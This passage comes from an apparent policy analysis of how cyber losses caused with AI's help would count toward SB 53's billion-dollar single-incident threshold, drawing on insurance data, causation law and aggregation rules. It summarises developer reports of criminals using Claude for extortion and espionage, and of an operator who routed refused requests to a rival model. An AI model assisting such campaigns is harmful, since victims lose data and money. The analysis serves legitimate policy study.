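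If AI doubles the number of attacks but not their size, which would continue the pattern that Eling and colleagues found, expected losses rise by $15 billion a year. The average wait for a billion-dollar attack falls only to about 14 years. Over a decade, the expected extra losses total $150 billion, but there is still a 49 percent chance that no single attack causes more than $1 billion in losses.

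If AI instead doubled the cost of each attack, expected losses would also reach $30 billion a year, but the wait for a billion-dollar attack would fall to 10 years. A single-incident threshold is therefore more sensitive to larger attacks than to more frequent ones.

The results also depend heavily on the exponent.

| Exponent | Average loss | Expected total per year | Attacks above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
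| 2.0 | $100,000 | $10 billion | One in 4,000 years |
| 1.5 | $150,000 | $15 billion | One in 28 years |
| 1.2 | $300,000 | $30 billion | One in 1.5 years |
| 0.9 | No finite average | No finite total | 13 a year |

No year has had anywhere near 13 attacks that each caused a billion dollars in losses, so the published exponents cannot apply to every attack from $50,000 upwards. They describe only the largest losses in each database. For the same reason, the 28-year figure illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast.

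### When attacks share a cause

So far the calculation has treated every attack as independent. Suppose instead that 10,000 of the 100,000 attacks each year exploit the same flaw in a popular program. The expected total is still $15 billion, and no victim loses more than before, but those 10,000 attacks together cost about $1.5 billion. A billion-dollar event therefore happens every year if an official counts them as one event, while the wait is still 28 years if the official counts each intrusion separately.

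The historical record also depends on whether losses are added across victims. Johansmeyer lists 24 cyber events since 1998 that each hit many victims, and 22 of them cost at least $1 billion in 2025 dollars. Nine of those 22 have happened since 2005, or about one every two years. He leaves out large losses from attacks on a single victim, so every loss on the list is a sum across victims.

Some entries group losses very broadly. Johansmeyer counts Zeus, a program for stealing from bank accounts, as one event that cost $3 billion at the time, although many separate gangs bought and used it over several years. A court applying SB 53 would be unlikely to call all of their thefts a single incident. Another entry, the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, followed a faulty update to a security program and involved no attacker.

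The estimates are also weak. Johansmeyer collected his 93 figures from 20 sources, including popular articles ranking the worst computer viruses. Ten events have only one estimate or several identical ones. The only source for the Chernobyl virus of 1998 gave a range from $250 million to "several billion", and he chose $1 billion, which he describes as close to guesswork.

Recent events are better documented, but experts still disagree about the size of the losses. Estimates range from $1 billion to $15.8 billion for MOVEit and from $1 billion to $5.4 billion for CrowdStrike. Johansmeyer chose $1 billion for MOVEit after consulting an insurance expert. At that figure, MOVEit, one of the clearest recent cases of dispersed loss, might narrowly miss SB 53's threshold even if it counted as a single incident.

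### AI in insurers' models and prices

AI could change several inputs of a catastrophe model at once. Criminals might attack more firms, exploit a shared flaw before its users have installed a fix, or keep victims offline for longer. Ford (2026), an executive at CyberCube, which sells models of accumulation, argues in *AI turns cyber from a frequency story into an accumulation one* that accumulation will become the main problem. The data Eling and colleagues analysed show growth mainly in frequency, but end before criminals had access to capable AI agents.

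Firms can also lose money when an AI system that many of them use fails without any attack. SB 53's cyberattack clause would not apply to such a failure, however much it cost. According to *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026), CyberCube made a grid of six families of AI-related events and eleven types of insurance policy. The company left every square blank because each insurer has to work out what its own policies would cover.

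Insurers disagree about whether they could pay for the worst cases. Henderson and colleagues consider a $200 billion loss massive but manageable, because two natural disasters in the past 20 years cost more than that. Researchers at the reinsurer Swiss Re and the London School of Economics concluded that an extreme accumulation of losses exceeds what private companies can bear (Hinton, 2026, in *Swiss Re*). The US government's backstop for terrorism insurance might not help, because a cyberattack may not meet its criteria (Hermann, in *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*).

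Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* (2026) records a fourth consecutive year of falling cyber insurance rates. *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) reports that rates were still falling in October 2026, despite a warning from JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, that AI had raised cyber risk tenfold. The falling rates are some evidence that AI had not yet caused a large rise in insured losses, but this evidence is limited because competition also pushes prices down and policy limits protect insurers from much of the damage a large attack would do.

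Insurers may also have paid for losses involving AI without knowing it. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* that the insurer Allianz found that such losses often appear under cyber, product liability or directors' liability claims, and that most insurers cannot yet track them. Employees often use AI tools without approval or records, which makes it hard to trace a tool's part in a loss. An insurer may therefore know that 500 claims came from one software flaw without knowing whether the attacker used a frontier model to exploit it.

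## Reports of AI-enabled crime and the attribution of losses to a model

Attributing a loss to an AI model requires establishing which losses an attack caused, who carried it out, and how much the model contributed. Accountants have methods for counting losses, and investigators have methods for identifying attackers, but there is no established way to measure a model's contribution. The people with evidence about that contribution seldom know what the victims lost. A developer, for example, can read what a criminal typed into its model without learning the criminal's name or the size of the losses.

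### Campaigns that developers have reported

AI companies monitor the use of their models for signs of crime, and some publish what they find. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an early case. A criminal used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and threatened to publish it.

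The Japan Times (2025) reported ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000, while The Hacker News (2025) quoted a company statement that some exceeded $500,000. If all 17 organisations had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1 percent of SB 53's threshold. A demand is also a poor measure of loss, since a victim may refuse to pay and still spend a large sum on repairs.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes attacks on about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, by a group the company believes is Chinese state-sponsored. The group got into a small number of them, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Reveals it Detected and Stymied a Recent Cyber Breach*. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the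 operation independently.

That percentage is a share of the work, which may be very different from a share of the damage. The model added nothing to the loss if the group would otherwise have broken into the same organisations by hand, but the whole loss depended on the model if the group lacked the staff to try.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The table lists some of these cases alongside the two from 2025. Anthropic observed all of these campaigns.

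| Campaign | Victims or targets | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | At least 17 organisations | Demanded: $75,000 to $500,000 or more each |
| Chinese espionage, 2025 | About 30 targets, a small number breached | Not stated |
| Russian espionage | More than 20 organisations targeted | Not stated |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | About 50 organisations targeted | Not stated |
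| Hacktivist against European political groups | 42 targets, at least 14 breached | Not stated |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group | Several companies, including one software supplier with about 200 affected customers and another with thousands | Demanded, but amounts not stated |
| Intruder at hotel-booking and payment platforms | One victim that lost 26 gigabytes of data | Sought: $1.5 million to $2.5 million |
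| Network of deceptive dating apps | At least 25,000 users in two weeks | Users paid to send messages; total not stated |

None of these campaigns has a measured loss. The dating apps come closest to a case of dispersed loss. Their operator advertised conversations with real people, but three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. The 25,000 users would have had to lose an average of $40,000 each for the total to reach $1 billion. Even if the apps had reached 25,000 new people every two weeks for a year, the average loss would have had to be about $1,500.

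Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or novel, so they do not show how common AI-enabled crime is. The company has a commercial interest in appearing vigilant, but it also describes safeguards that failed. In several of the most serious compromises, a human directed every step, which could put those compromises outside SB 53's cyberattack clause.

Anthropic's economic analysis is more useful for estimating losses than the individual cases are. The company believes AI reduces the labour and skill that a campaign requires but leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged, so targets that were barely worth attacking become profitable. For example, if a break-in at a small firm has a 10 percent chance of yielding $5,000, its expected return is $500. A criminal who would have to spend $800 on the attack has no financial reason to attempt it, but if AI cuts the cost to $100, attacking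 that firm and thousands like it becomes worthwhile. On this reasoning, growth should occur mainly in small losses, but Anthropic has not measured that growth.

### What victims and police can see

In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4 percent of all losses reported to it that year. The FBI did not record this category in 2023 or 2024, so a trend can't be measured yet.

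Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the total. The five categories of cyber threat account for only $6.3 million, and the 16 ransomware complaints that mentioned AI reported no losses. This pattern probably reflects whether victims can notice the use of AI. Someone may realise that a caller's voice was a computer-generated copy, but a company whose files are locked cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote the malicious code.

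The FBI compares the $632 million in investment fraud losses labelled as AI-related with the more than $8 billion lost to all investment fraud, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the gap would also exist if most of the fraudsters had used no AI. The $632 million could also include fraud committed without AI, because a victim of a fake "AI trading program" might mention AI in the complaint.

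At the reporting rates of 10 to 18 percent given earlier, true losses in this category would be roughly $5 billion to $9 billion, or less if unreported losses tend to be smaller. That figure would still cover only crimes in which victims noticed AI, and some of those crimes would have happened without it.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) considers AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms but does not rate them, because no available source records breaches by degree of AI involvement. The paper assumes that nearly all sophisticated attacks on the sector now involve AI in some way. If so, a count of AI-enabled attacks is almost the same as a count of sophisticated attacks and does not show what the AI added.

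### Three tests of causation

SB 53 requires a "material contribution" but does not define the term, so a court or agency would probably look to tests from other areas of law.

The strictest test of causation is but-for cause, which is met only if the harm would not have happened without the act. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man had died after taking heroin and several other drugs, and experts could not say that he would have lived without the heroin. The US Supreme Court held that the dealer could not receive the longer sentence that applies when death "results from" a drug sale.

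In negligence cases, California courts usually ask whether the conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm, meaning one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that was more than remote or trivial. The state's standard jury instruction generally excludes conduct if the same harm would have occurred without it, so in most cases this test gives the same answer as the but-for test, although it sounds looser.

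Material contribution can be looser still. In *Bonnington Castings v. Wardlaw* (1956), a Scottish steelworker fell ill after breathing silica dust from two sources, only one of which was his employer's fault. The House of Lords allowed him to recover damages because the dust from that source had contributed more than negligibly to his disease. He did not have to prove that he would have stayed healthy without it. The case does not bind California courts, but it shows how "material contribution" can include a cause that fails the but-for test.

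The choice of causation test matters most for crimes that AI made cheaper, faster or more frequent. Suppose a gang would have stolen $60,000 from a firm without AI, and using a model only saved the gang a week of work. The model is not a but-for cause of the loss, and probably not a substantial factor under California's instruction. It could still count as a material contribution, because it did most of the work involved in the theft.

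If AI makes a theft faster, it may be a but-for cause of part of the loss. Anthropic describes one intruder who went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If a slower intruder would have caused half the loss before the security team stopped the theft, only the other half depended on the model.

Losses are hardest to attribute to a model when AI makes crime more frequent. Suppose the gang in the earlier example, which robbed 20,000 small firms, could have robbed only 8,000 without AI. The model was then a but-for cause of 12,000 break-ins, but nobody can say which ones. Each firm has a 60 percent chance of being one of the extra victims.

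Courts have faced this problem in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court applying California law required families to show that a morning-sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. An increase that large was needed to make it more likely than not that the drug had caused any particular child's injury. By that reasoning, because AI multiplied the number of break-ins by 2.5, all 20,000 would count, for a total of $1.2 billion. If the gang could have robbed 12,000 firms without AI, the multiple would be 1.67 and none of the break-ins would count, although AI would still have added 8,000 victims.

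A but-for test would also allow the defence, familiar from SB 1047, that the attacker would have used a rival's model. This is plausible, since Anthropic found a platform for biology researchers whose operator had set it up to send a competitor the requests that Claude refused. But if every developer can make this argument, no individual model is a but-for cause of the loss, even when AI as a whole is responsible for most of it. The result depends on whether the test imagines a world without one company's model or a world without any capable AI. A law that regulates individual developers could reasonably use either comparison.

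### The added loss and the missing comparison

Economists and risk analysts would usually measure the model's effect by subtraction:

Added loss = (N₁ × L₁) − (N₀ × L₀)

N₁ is the number of successful attacks with AI, and L₁ is the average loss from each. N₀ and L₀ are the same quantities without AI. In the example, N₁ is 20,000 and L₁ is $60,000, for a total of $1.2 billion. If the gang could have robbed 8,000 firms without AI at the same average loss, the added loss is $1.2 billion minus $480 million, or $720 million.

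Nobody can observe the 8,000, and the result changes greatly with that number.

| Break-ins without AI | Loss without AI | Added loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1.2 billion |
| 3,000 | $180 million | $1.02 billion |
| 8,000 | $480 million | $720 million |
| 16,000 | $960 million | $240 million |
| 20,000 | $1.2 billion | $0 |

AI may also change the average loss per victim. Without AI, the gang might have concentrated on 6,000 larger firms that lost $100,000 each. AI would then have added $600 million in losses, doubling the total while more than tripling the number of victims.

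SB 53 refers to damage to which a model materially contributes and does not mention subtracting losses that would have happened anyway. The campaign's full $1.2 billion could count under that wording, even though AI added only $720 million. The $720 million figure would still help show whether the contribution was material, and it is the better measure of how much harm a safer model could have prevented.

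The crime rate before criminals had capable AI is an imperfect baseline for measuring AI's effect, because other things also changed over the same period. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats AI's effect on the frequency of attacks as unknown, partly because better detection could explain an observed increase.

A stronger method is to compare groups that gained access to AI with groups that did not. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) does this for Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected companies AI to find flaws in their own software. It compares changes at those companies with changes at Chinese firms and at 26 other large firms that did not yet have access.

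In the main period, attackers exploited 59 flaws at the Glasswing companies within three months of publication and eight at the Chinese firms. These counts are not directly comparable because exploitation of the Chinese firms' flaws took longer to detect. The 26 other firms were a better match, with detection rates within 90 days almost identical to those of the Glasswing companies. The study found no evidence that attackers had exploited the additional flaws that came to light through AI.

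This evidence is about defenders' use of AI, and it counts exploited flaws instead of monetary losses. A similar study of attackers would need to compare criminal groups that had AI with similar groups that did not. Researchers can look up which companies joined Glasswing, but they have no such record of which criminal groups use AI.

### Estimates of the added risk

Because they lack a comparison group, researchers have asked experts to estimate the missing numbers. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Most of the core team worked at SaferAI, a French non-profit. Each model calculates expected damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and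 the damage from a success.

The team first estimated these quantities for a world with negligible criminal use of AI, using older threat data, case studies and a specialist's review of each model. Experts then estimated how the quantities would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve security tasks of a given difficulty. The tasks came from two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of hacking competition problems, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. Finally, the team drew thousands of random values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of total damage.

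Because the four quantities multiply, modest changes can have a large combined effect. If AI raises each by 20 percent, expected damage slightly more than doubles. Uncertainty also compounds. If each quantity might rise by anywhere from 0 to 50 percent, expected damage could be anywhere from unchanged to about five times as high.

The best AI systems of late 2025 raised estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. The estimate rose further for a hypothetical system that could solve every benchmark task. AI has improved considerably since late 2025, so the second estimate is probably more relevant now. None of the four quantities was consistently the main cause of the increase.

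Estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, partly because of a flaw in the method. If the baseline is a 90 percent chance of a $1 million loss and a 10 percent chance of a $50 million loss, the average loss is $5.9 million. An estimator who overlooks the rare large loss and answers "$2 million with AI" has doubled the typical loss but cut the average by two-thirds. Murray and colleagues found that some of their estimators had made roughly this mistake.

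Those estimators were five imaginary experts played by the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached agreed to take part, and they estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. The researchers relied on the simulated experts for the rest. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimate.

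Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They assume that attackers have full access to AI without effective safeguards, and they do not model improvements by defenders. Both choices could make the estimates too high. They also do not model rare, extreme losses separately, which could make the estimates too low.

Even accurate estimates would not settle whether an attack met a single-incident threshold, because the models give expected yearly damage for a whole class of attacks. They also distinguish a campaign, which may reach thousands of targets, from an attack, which has one. In a scenario about criminals who steal and sell passwords, the researchers assumed that the campaign's preparation always succeeded and calculated risk target by target. This is reasonable for estimating yearly damage, but it discards the information needed to add up the losses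 from one campaign.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula to translate AI companies' own risk thresholds into expected harm. It adds a multiplier for how a company releases its model. The multiplier is 1 for access through a public online service, lower for restricted access, and can be higher for a downloadable model because users can copy it and remove its safeguards. The paper describes its inputs as the researchers' own illustrative assumptions.

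Anterola and colleagues use Lukosiute and colleagues' estimate of about $500 billion a year as their baseline for a world without AI. That estimate is far too uncertain for an extra $1 billion to be detectable. Part of it also comes from a 2025 survey, when some criminals were already using AI, so the baseline may include some AI-enabled harm. Anterola and colleagues caution that a yearly total that includes defence spending is not comparable with SB 53's property damage from a single incident.

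### Who holds the records

The best direct evidence of a model's contribution is the developer's log of what the user asked and what the model did. Investigators may be unable to get this log, and developers agree not to keep a record of the content for some business customers. Even a complete log can list activity under the wrong person's name. Anthropic found that the hacktivist in the table had worked for a month using only access keys stolen from Anthropic customers, so the activity appeared under those customers' names.

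Attackers also combine models. The dating-app operator used Claude for conversations, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to make pictures. No developer's log covered the whole operation. If such a scheme caused a billion dollars in losses, each developer could argue that its share was too small to be material.

Users sometimes do not know which model they are using. Anthropic discovered that the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. Another group sold cheap access to "Claude" that connected buyers to a different model. A criminal who confessed to using a particular model could therefore be honestly mistaken.

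Downloadable models create a larger gap, because an attacker can run one on a private computer and leave no record with any provider. Unless investigators recover the computer, they have to infer the use of AI from the speed or style of the attack, which a skilled team with ordinary automation could match. A downloaded model may also fall below the computing threshold for a frontier model, in which case SB 53 would not cover its contribution, however large.

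Evidence about victims is just as scattered. When an affiliate of ShinyHunters broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, Anthropic could see the theft through the attacker's use of Claude. The cost of responding fell on the supplier and perhaps on each of the customers, who may have different insurers, report to different police forces or tell nobody. To total the losses, an investigator would have to get the list of victims from the supplier or Anthropic, then ask each company what it had spent.

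## How other laws and insurance contracts add related incidents together

An investigator with a complete list of victims and costs would still have to decide which losses to count together. Lawmakers and insurers have faced that decision for decades and have written several rules for it. Some rules combine the repeated losses of one organisation, while others combine losses across victims, and only the latter can deal with dispersed losses.

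The nine-month campaign against 20,000 small firms, with its $1.2 billion in losses, is a convenient test for each rule.

### Rules that combine one organisation's incidents

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Its definition of an incident, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *(Item 106) Cybersecurity*, includes "a series of related unauthorized occurrences" on or through the company's information systems. According to a summary on JD Supra, the SEC included such series because attacks sometimes compound over time.

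The SEC gave two examples of related attacks when it adopted the rule in 2023. In one, the same attacker hits a company with many small attacks that are similar in form and close in time. In the other, several attackers exploit the same vulnerability in one company's systems. A shared vulnerability can therefore link attacks by unrelated attackers.

The SEC had also proposed that companies disclose immaterial incidents that became material when added together. It dropped that requirement from the final rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Adopts Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules for Public Companies*. The final rule adds together only related incidents at one company. Even if all 20,000 firms were listed on a stock exchange, each would consider only whether its own $60,000 loss was material.

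The European Union has more precise rules. Regulation 2024/2690 applies to cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces and certain other digital businesses under NIS2, the EU's directive on network security. One of its tests for a significant incident is a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5 percent of the company's annual turnover, whichever is lower. Smaller incidents count collectively as one significant incident if they meet three conditions:

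- at least two of them occurred within six months;
- they have the same apparent root cause;
- together they exceed the financial threshold.

Suppose a cloud provider with a turnover of €20 million suffers three intrusions in five months, all through the same flaw and each costing €200,000. No single intrusion is significant on financial grounds, but together they cost €600,000 and the company must report them. If the third intrusion comes eight months after the first, no six-month period contains all three, and the company can combine at most €400,000 in losses.

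Regulation 2024/1772 has a similar rule for banks, insurers and other financial firms under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). It uses the same six-month period and root-cause test, but the combined incidents must meet DORA's criteria for a major incident, which include effects on critical services as well as financial losses. Most firms must check for recurring incidents every month. Both regulations refer to an "apparent" root cause, so a company can act on its best current explanation without waiting for a full forensic investigation.

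Neither regulation adds one company's losses to another's. A related EU regulation from 2025 lets a technology supplier file a single report for several financial firms affected by the same incident, but only if the incident already counts as major for each firm. Filing a shared report therefore doesn't help small losses reach a threshold.

### Course of conduct in federal hacking cases

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, some hacking offences become felonies when the loss reaches $5,000. That threshold is comparatively small, but losses to different victims can be added together to reach it. Title 18 of the U.S. Code counts "loss to 1 or more persons during any 1-year period" and, in proceedings brought by the federal government, loss from "a related course of conduct affecting 1 or more other protected computers". In practice, nearly every computer connected to the internet is a protected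 computer.

The Department of Justice's manual *Prosecuting Computer Crimes* (2015) explains that federal prosecutors may add up the losses one intruder causes to all victims within a year if those losses result from a related course of conduct. Five break-ins to one network at $1,000 each would reach the threshold, as would a worm that caused a $1 loss on each of 5,000 computers.

Congress added the reference to a course of conduct in October 2001, after judges had struggled with losses spread over several victims. Earlier that year, in a case about the advertising company DoubleClick, a federal court in New York held that victims could combine their losses only if the losses came from a single act. The amendment let federal prosecutors combine losses from a course of conduct. California's legislators made the opposite change in 2025, when they deleted "course of conduct" from SB 53 and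 kept "single incident".

The act helps private plaintiffs less, because its wording about a course of conduct applies only to the government's cases. But a victim can still add together losses from several intrusions to reach $5,000. In *Creative Computing v. Getloaded.com* (2004), a company that had repeatedly broken into a competitor's website argued that a single unauthorised access had to cause the whole $5,000 loss. A federal appeals court rejected that argument because it found no "single act" requirement in the statute.

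The federal rule would fairly clearly count all $1.2 billion in losses from the campaign against the small firms. One group exploiting one flaw is a strong example of a related course of conduct, and the campaign's nine months fit within the rule's one-year period. If the group kept going at the same pace for 18 months, it would cause $2.4 billion in losses, but no one-year period would contain more than $1.6 billion.

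The act also counts the loss that a failed attack would have caused if completed. SB 53 has no such rule, so an attack stopped at $300 million is hard to classify. Since 2008 the act has also accepted damage to ten or more protected computers within a year in place of the $5,000 loss. The Department of Justice recommends this option for botnets and for spyware on many individual computers, where the number of machines is easier to prove than the cost of each infection.

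The $5,000 threshold only helps decide whether a crime is a felony, so it offers little guidance on how to prove a billion-dollar loss. Federal sentencing is a closer comparison, because the guidelines increase the recommended sentence for fraud as losses grow, in steps that run to hundreds of millions of dollars. Judges can include losses from other offences that were part of the same course of conduct or a common scheme or plan. Offences belong to a common scheme if at least one factor substantially connects them, such as the same victims, accomplices, purpose or method. Judges identify a course of conduct by considering how similar the offences are, how regularly they occur and how much time separates them.

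### One plan and many thefts in California

In *People v. Bailey* (1961), the California Supreme Court considered the case of a woman who had obtained a series of welfare payments by fraud. Each payment was too small for grand theft, the more serious form of the crime, but the total was large enough. The court held that the takings were one offence if they came from "one intention, one general impulse, and one plan".

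Lower courts then extended *Bailey* to reduce several large thefts to a single crime, which benefited defendants. The state Supreme Court stopped this in *People v. Whitmer* (2014). The manager of a motorcycle dealership had arranged 20 fraudulent sales, and the court held that separate and distinct thefts could support separate convictions even if they were part of one scheme. It did not apply the new rule to the manager, because earlier decisions had favoured him.

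Under *Whitmer*, thefts committed under one plan may count as separate thefts. Prosecutors can still combine small thefts to reach the grand theft threshold, now $950. The legislature wrote that power into the Penal Code in 2022, using the test from *Bailey*, and made clear in 2024 that the related thefts could have different victims and take place in different counties. Evidence of a single plan may include the same defendants, similar acts, or acts within 90 days of each other.

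The group that attacked the small firms would probably meet this test to the extent that its victims' losses were stolen property. The campaign lasted longer than 90 days, but falling within that period is only one kind of evidence, and the same people used the same method throughout. Grand theft would leave out the part of the $1.2 billion that victims spent repairing computers, because the thieves did not take that money.

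Another section of the Penal Code adds prison time for patterns of fraud or embezzlement that cost more than $100,000. It treats felonies as related if they are not isolated events and either have the same or similar purpose, result, offenders, victims or methods, or are otherwise interrelated. California's legislators already had this definition in state law when they wrote SB 1047's wording on multiple related incidents, but they did not use it.

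### A test for each act and a test for the year

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA) combines a small loss threshold for each attack with a much larger one for the whole year. The federal government shares the cost of insured terrorism losses so that private insurers can afford to offer coverage. According to *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* (Webel, 2025), the Treasury Secretary must first certify an attack as an act of terrorism, and the attack must cause more than $5 million in losses to qualify. Insurers' total losses from certified attacks in the year must then exceed $200 million. After that, each insurer pays a deductible of 20 percent of its relevant premiums, and the government reimburses 80 percent of its remaining losses.

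Seven certified attacks that each cost insurers $30 million would total $210 million and exceed the annual test, although none would come close alone. The attacks need not share a cause, an attacker or a method, but minor incidents that fall below the $5 million test do not count.

This design might not cover the campaign against the small firms. If each break-in is a separate act, its $60,000 loss is far below the $5 million minimum, so none would qualify and the annual total would be zero. If the whole campaign is one act, fully insured losses at 84 firms would be enough to meet the $5 million minimum. The campaign could still fail the annual test, which counts only insured losses. If 10 percent of its losses were insured, it would contribute only $120 million toward the $200 million threshold.

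The campaign would also fail to qualify for a reason unrelated to how losses are counted. Naamane (2025), in *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act*, explains that the act requires an attempt to coerce the population or influence the government, while many cyberattacks are purely for financial gain. An attack may also fail to qualify because it is not violent or dangerous enough, or because the damage occurred outside the United States.

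Unlike the AI laws, TRIA names an official, the Treasury Secretary, to decide what counts as an act of terrorism. The Secretary must make the decision personally, and courts cannot review it under *Title I of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, the Treasury Department's consolidated text of the law. No Secretary has ever certified an attack, so how the official would distinguish one act from several remains untested.

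The program expires at the end of 2027, and both houses of Congress have voted to extend it to 2034. The House passed its bill 373 to 15, according to *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty* (Recamara, 2026). The Senate passed a different version on September 28, 2026, so the two houses still had to agree on one text, according to *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026).

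The House bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), would raise the minimum for one act to $10 million from 2029. Its sponsor, Representative Mike Flood, said this would keep pace with inflation. Webel calculates that the original $5 million would have been worth nearly $9 million in 2025. The House bill does not change the $200 million annual test, and the U.S. Senate's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in April, changes neither amount. According to Hermann, a House committee voted 49 to 2 to reject an amendment that would have raised the annual test to $250 million.

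The House bill would also require the Treasury to announce a review within 30 days of starting it and normally to decide within another 90 days. If the Treasury lacked information, it could take up to a year from the date of the damage to decide. A year is a realistic period for adding up insured losses, and far longer than California's 15-day reporting deadline.

### One event or one originating cause

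Insurance contracts usually apply their limits and deductibles to each event, occurrence or claim, so counting losses as one event or several can change the payout by millions of dollars. For example, under a policy with a $100,000 deductible and a $5 million limit per event, a policyholder with 50 losses of $60,000 recovers nothing if they count as separate events and $2.9 million if they count as one. If each loss is $1 million, the policyholder recovers $45 million for separate events but only $5 million for one. Insurers and policyholders therefore each argue for a single event in some cases and separate events in others, and judges have had to develop tests that do not depend on which side benefits.

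The leading English case, *Axa Reinsurance v Field* (1996), concerned reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy to cover their own losses. The House of Lords held that losses from one "event" were not the same as losses from one "originating cause". Lord Mustill described an event as something that happens at a particular time and place and in a particular way. A cause, he said, can be a continuing state of affairs or the absence of something. He thought the word "originating" allowed the widest possible search for a factor that united the losses.

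An unpatched flaw in a popular program is a continuing state of affairs, so it fits Lord Mustill's account of an originating cause much better than his account of an event. A criminal group's decision to exploit that flaw could also be an originating cause. Either would probably allow the losses from the 20,000 break-ins to be added together, provided that the contract covered all of those losses.

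English courts and arbitrators decide whether several losses come from one event by looking at how closely the losses match in time, place and cause, and at the intentions of the people responsible. This test of the "unities" comes from an arbitration over Dawson's Field, a desert airstrip in Jordan where hijackers blew up three airliners within minutes of each other in 1970. The arbitrator, Michael Kerr, treated the destruction of the three airliners as one event.

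Attacks that share a plan are not necessarily one event. In *Aioi Nissay Dowa v Heraldglen* (2013), an English judge upheld a finding that the attacks on the two towers of the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001 were two events for reinsurance purposes. The same organisation had planned both, and the planes hit neighbouring buildings 17 minutes apart, but the hijackers had seized two separate aircraft. Break-ins at 20,000 firms over nine months would probably not be one event either, because they share a cause and an intention but are much more spread out in time and place. The NotPetya losses were arguably more closely linked in time and cause.

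The closest match to the small-firm example is *Lloyds TSB General Insurance v Lloyds Bank Group Insurance* (2003). A bank had paid more than £125 million to about 22,000 customers after its staff sold them unsuitable pensions. Its insurance policy had a deductible of £1 million for each claim, and no customer had received more than £35,000, so the bank could recover only if the claims counted together.

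The policy combined claims that resulted from a single act or omission, or from a "related series of acts or omissions". The bank argued that its failure to train and supervise its sales staff linked all the claims. The House of Lords disagreed. The bank's legal liability arose from the bad advice each customer had received, and 22,000 pieces of bad advice were not a single act. They were not a related series either, because Lord Hoffmann read that phrase as covering acts that together caused each of the claims, rather than similar acts that each caused a different one. The claims therefore could not be combined, and each remained below the deductible.

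A year earlier, a broader clause had produced the opposite result for very similar losses. *Countrywide Assured v Marshall* (2002) also concerned the mis-selling of pensions to many customers, but the policy referred to an originating cause. The judge accepted that a lack of proper training was the originating cause of the claims, so they counted together.

In *AIG Europe v Woodman* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that transactions are "related" only if they are connected with each other, not merely alike. Investors in two failed holiday developments, one in Turkey and the other in Morocco, had brought claims against a solicitors' firm. The firm's insurance policy combined claims from similar acts in "a series of related matters or transactions". The court found a connection between investors in the same development, because one trust over its assets protected them all, but not between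 investors in different developments.

Under that approach, the 20,000 firms' losses are less likely to be added together than one might expect. The break-ins are very similar, but most of the victims are connected only by the attacker and the software. A drafter who wants such losses to count together would do better to name the link, as the EU regulations do with "root cause", than to rely on the word "related".

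These are English decisions about contracts, and American courts don't have to follow them when interpreting SB 53. But they show how lawyers have understood phrases close to "single incident" in disputes over large sums. In ordinary usage, "incident" is much closer to "event" than to "originating cause", which gives a developer some support for counting each intrusion separately.

### Hours clauses and cyber policies

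Reinsurers often avoid arguments about the length of an event by setting a time limit. A typical hours clause combines losses from one storm only if they occur within 72 consecutive hours. For other disasters, the limit is often 168 hours (one week). The insurer buying the protection can usually choose when the period starts, so it picks the hours with the heaviest losses. Losses outside the period count as another event, with another deductible.

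At a steady pace, the group attacks about 513 firms a week. A 168-hour clause would divide the campaign into 39 events, each with losses of about $31 million. Under a 72-hour clause, each event would total about $13 million. Even under a 30-day clause, each would total only about $130 million.

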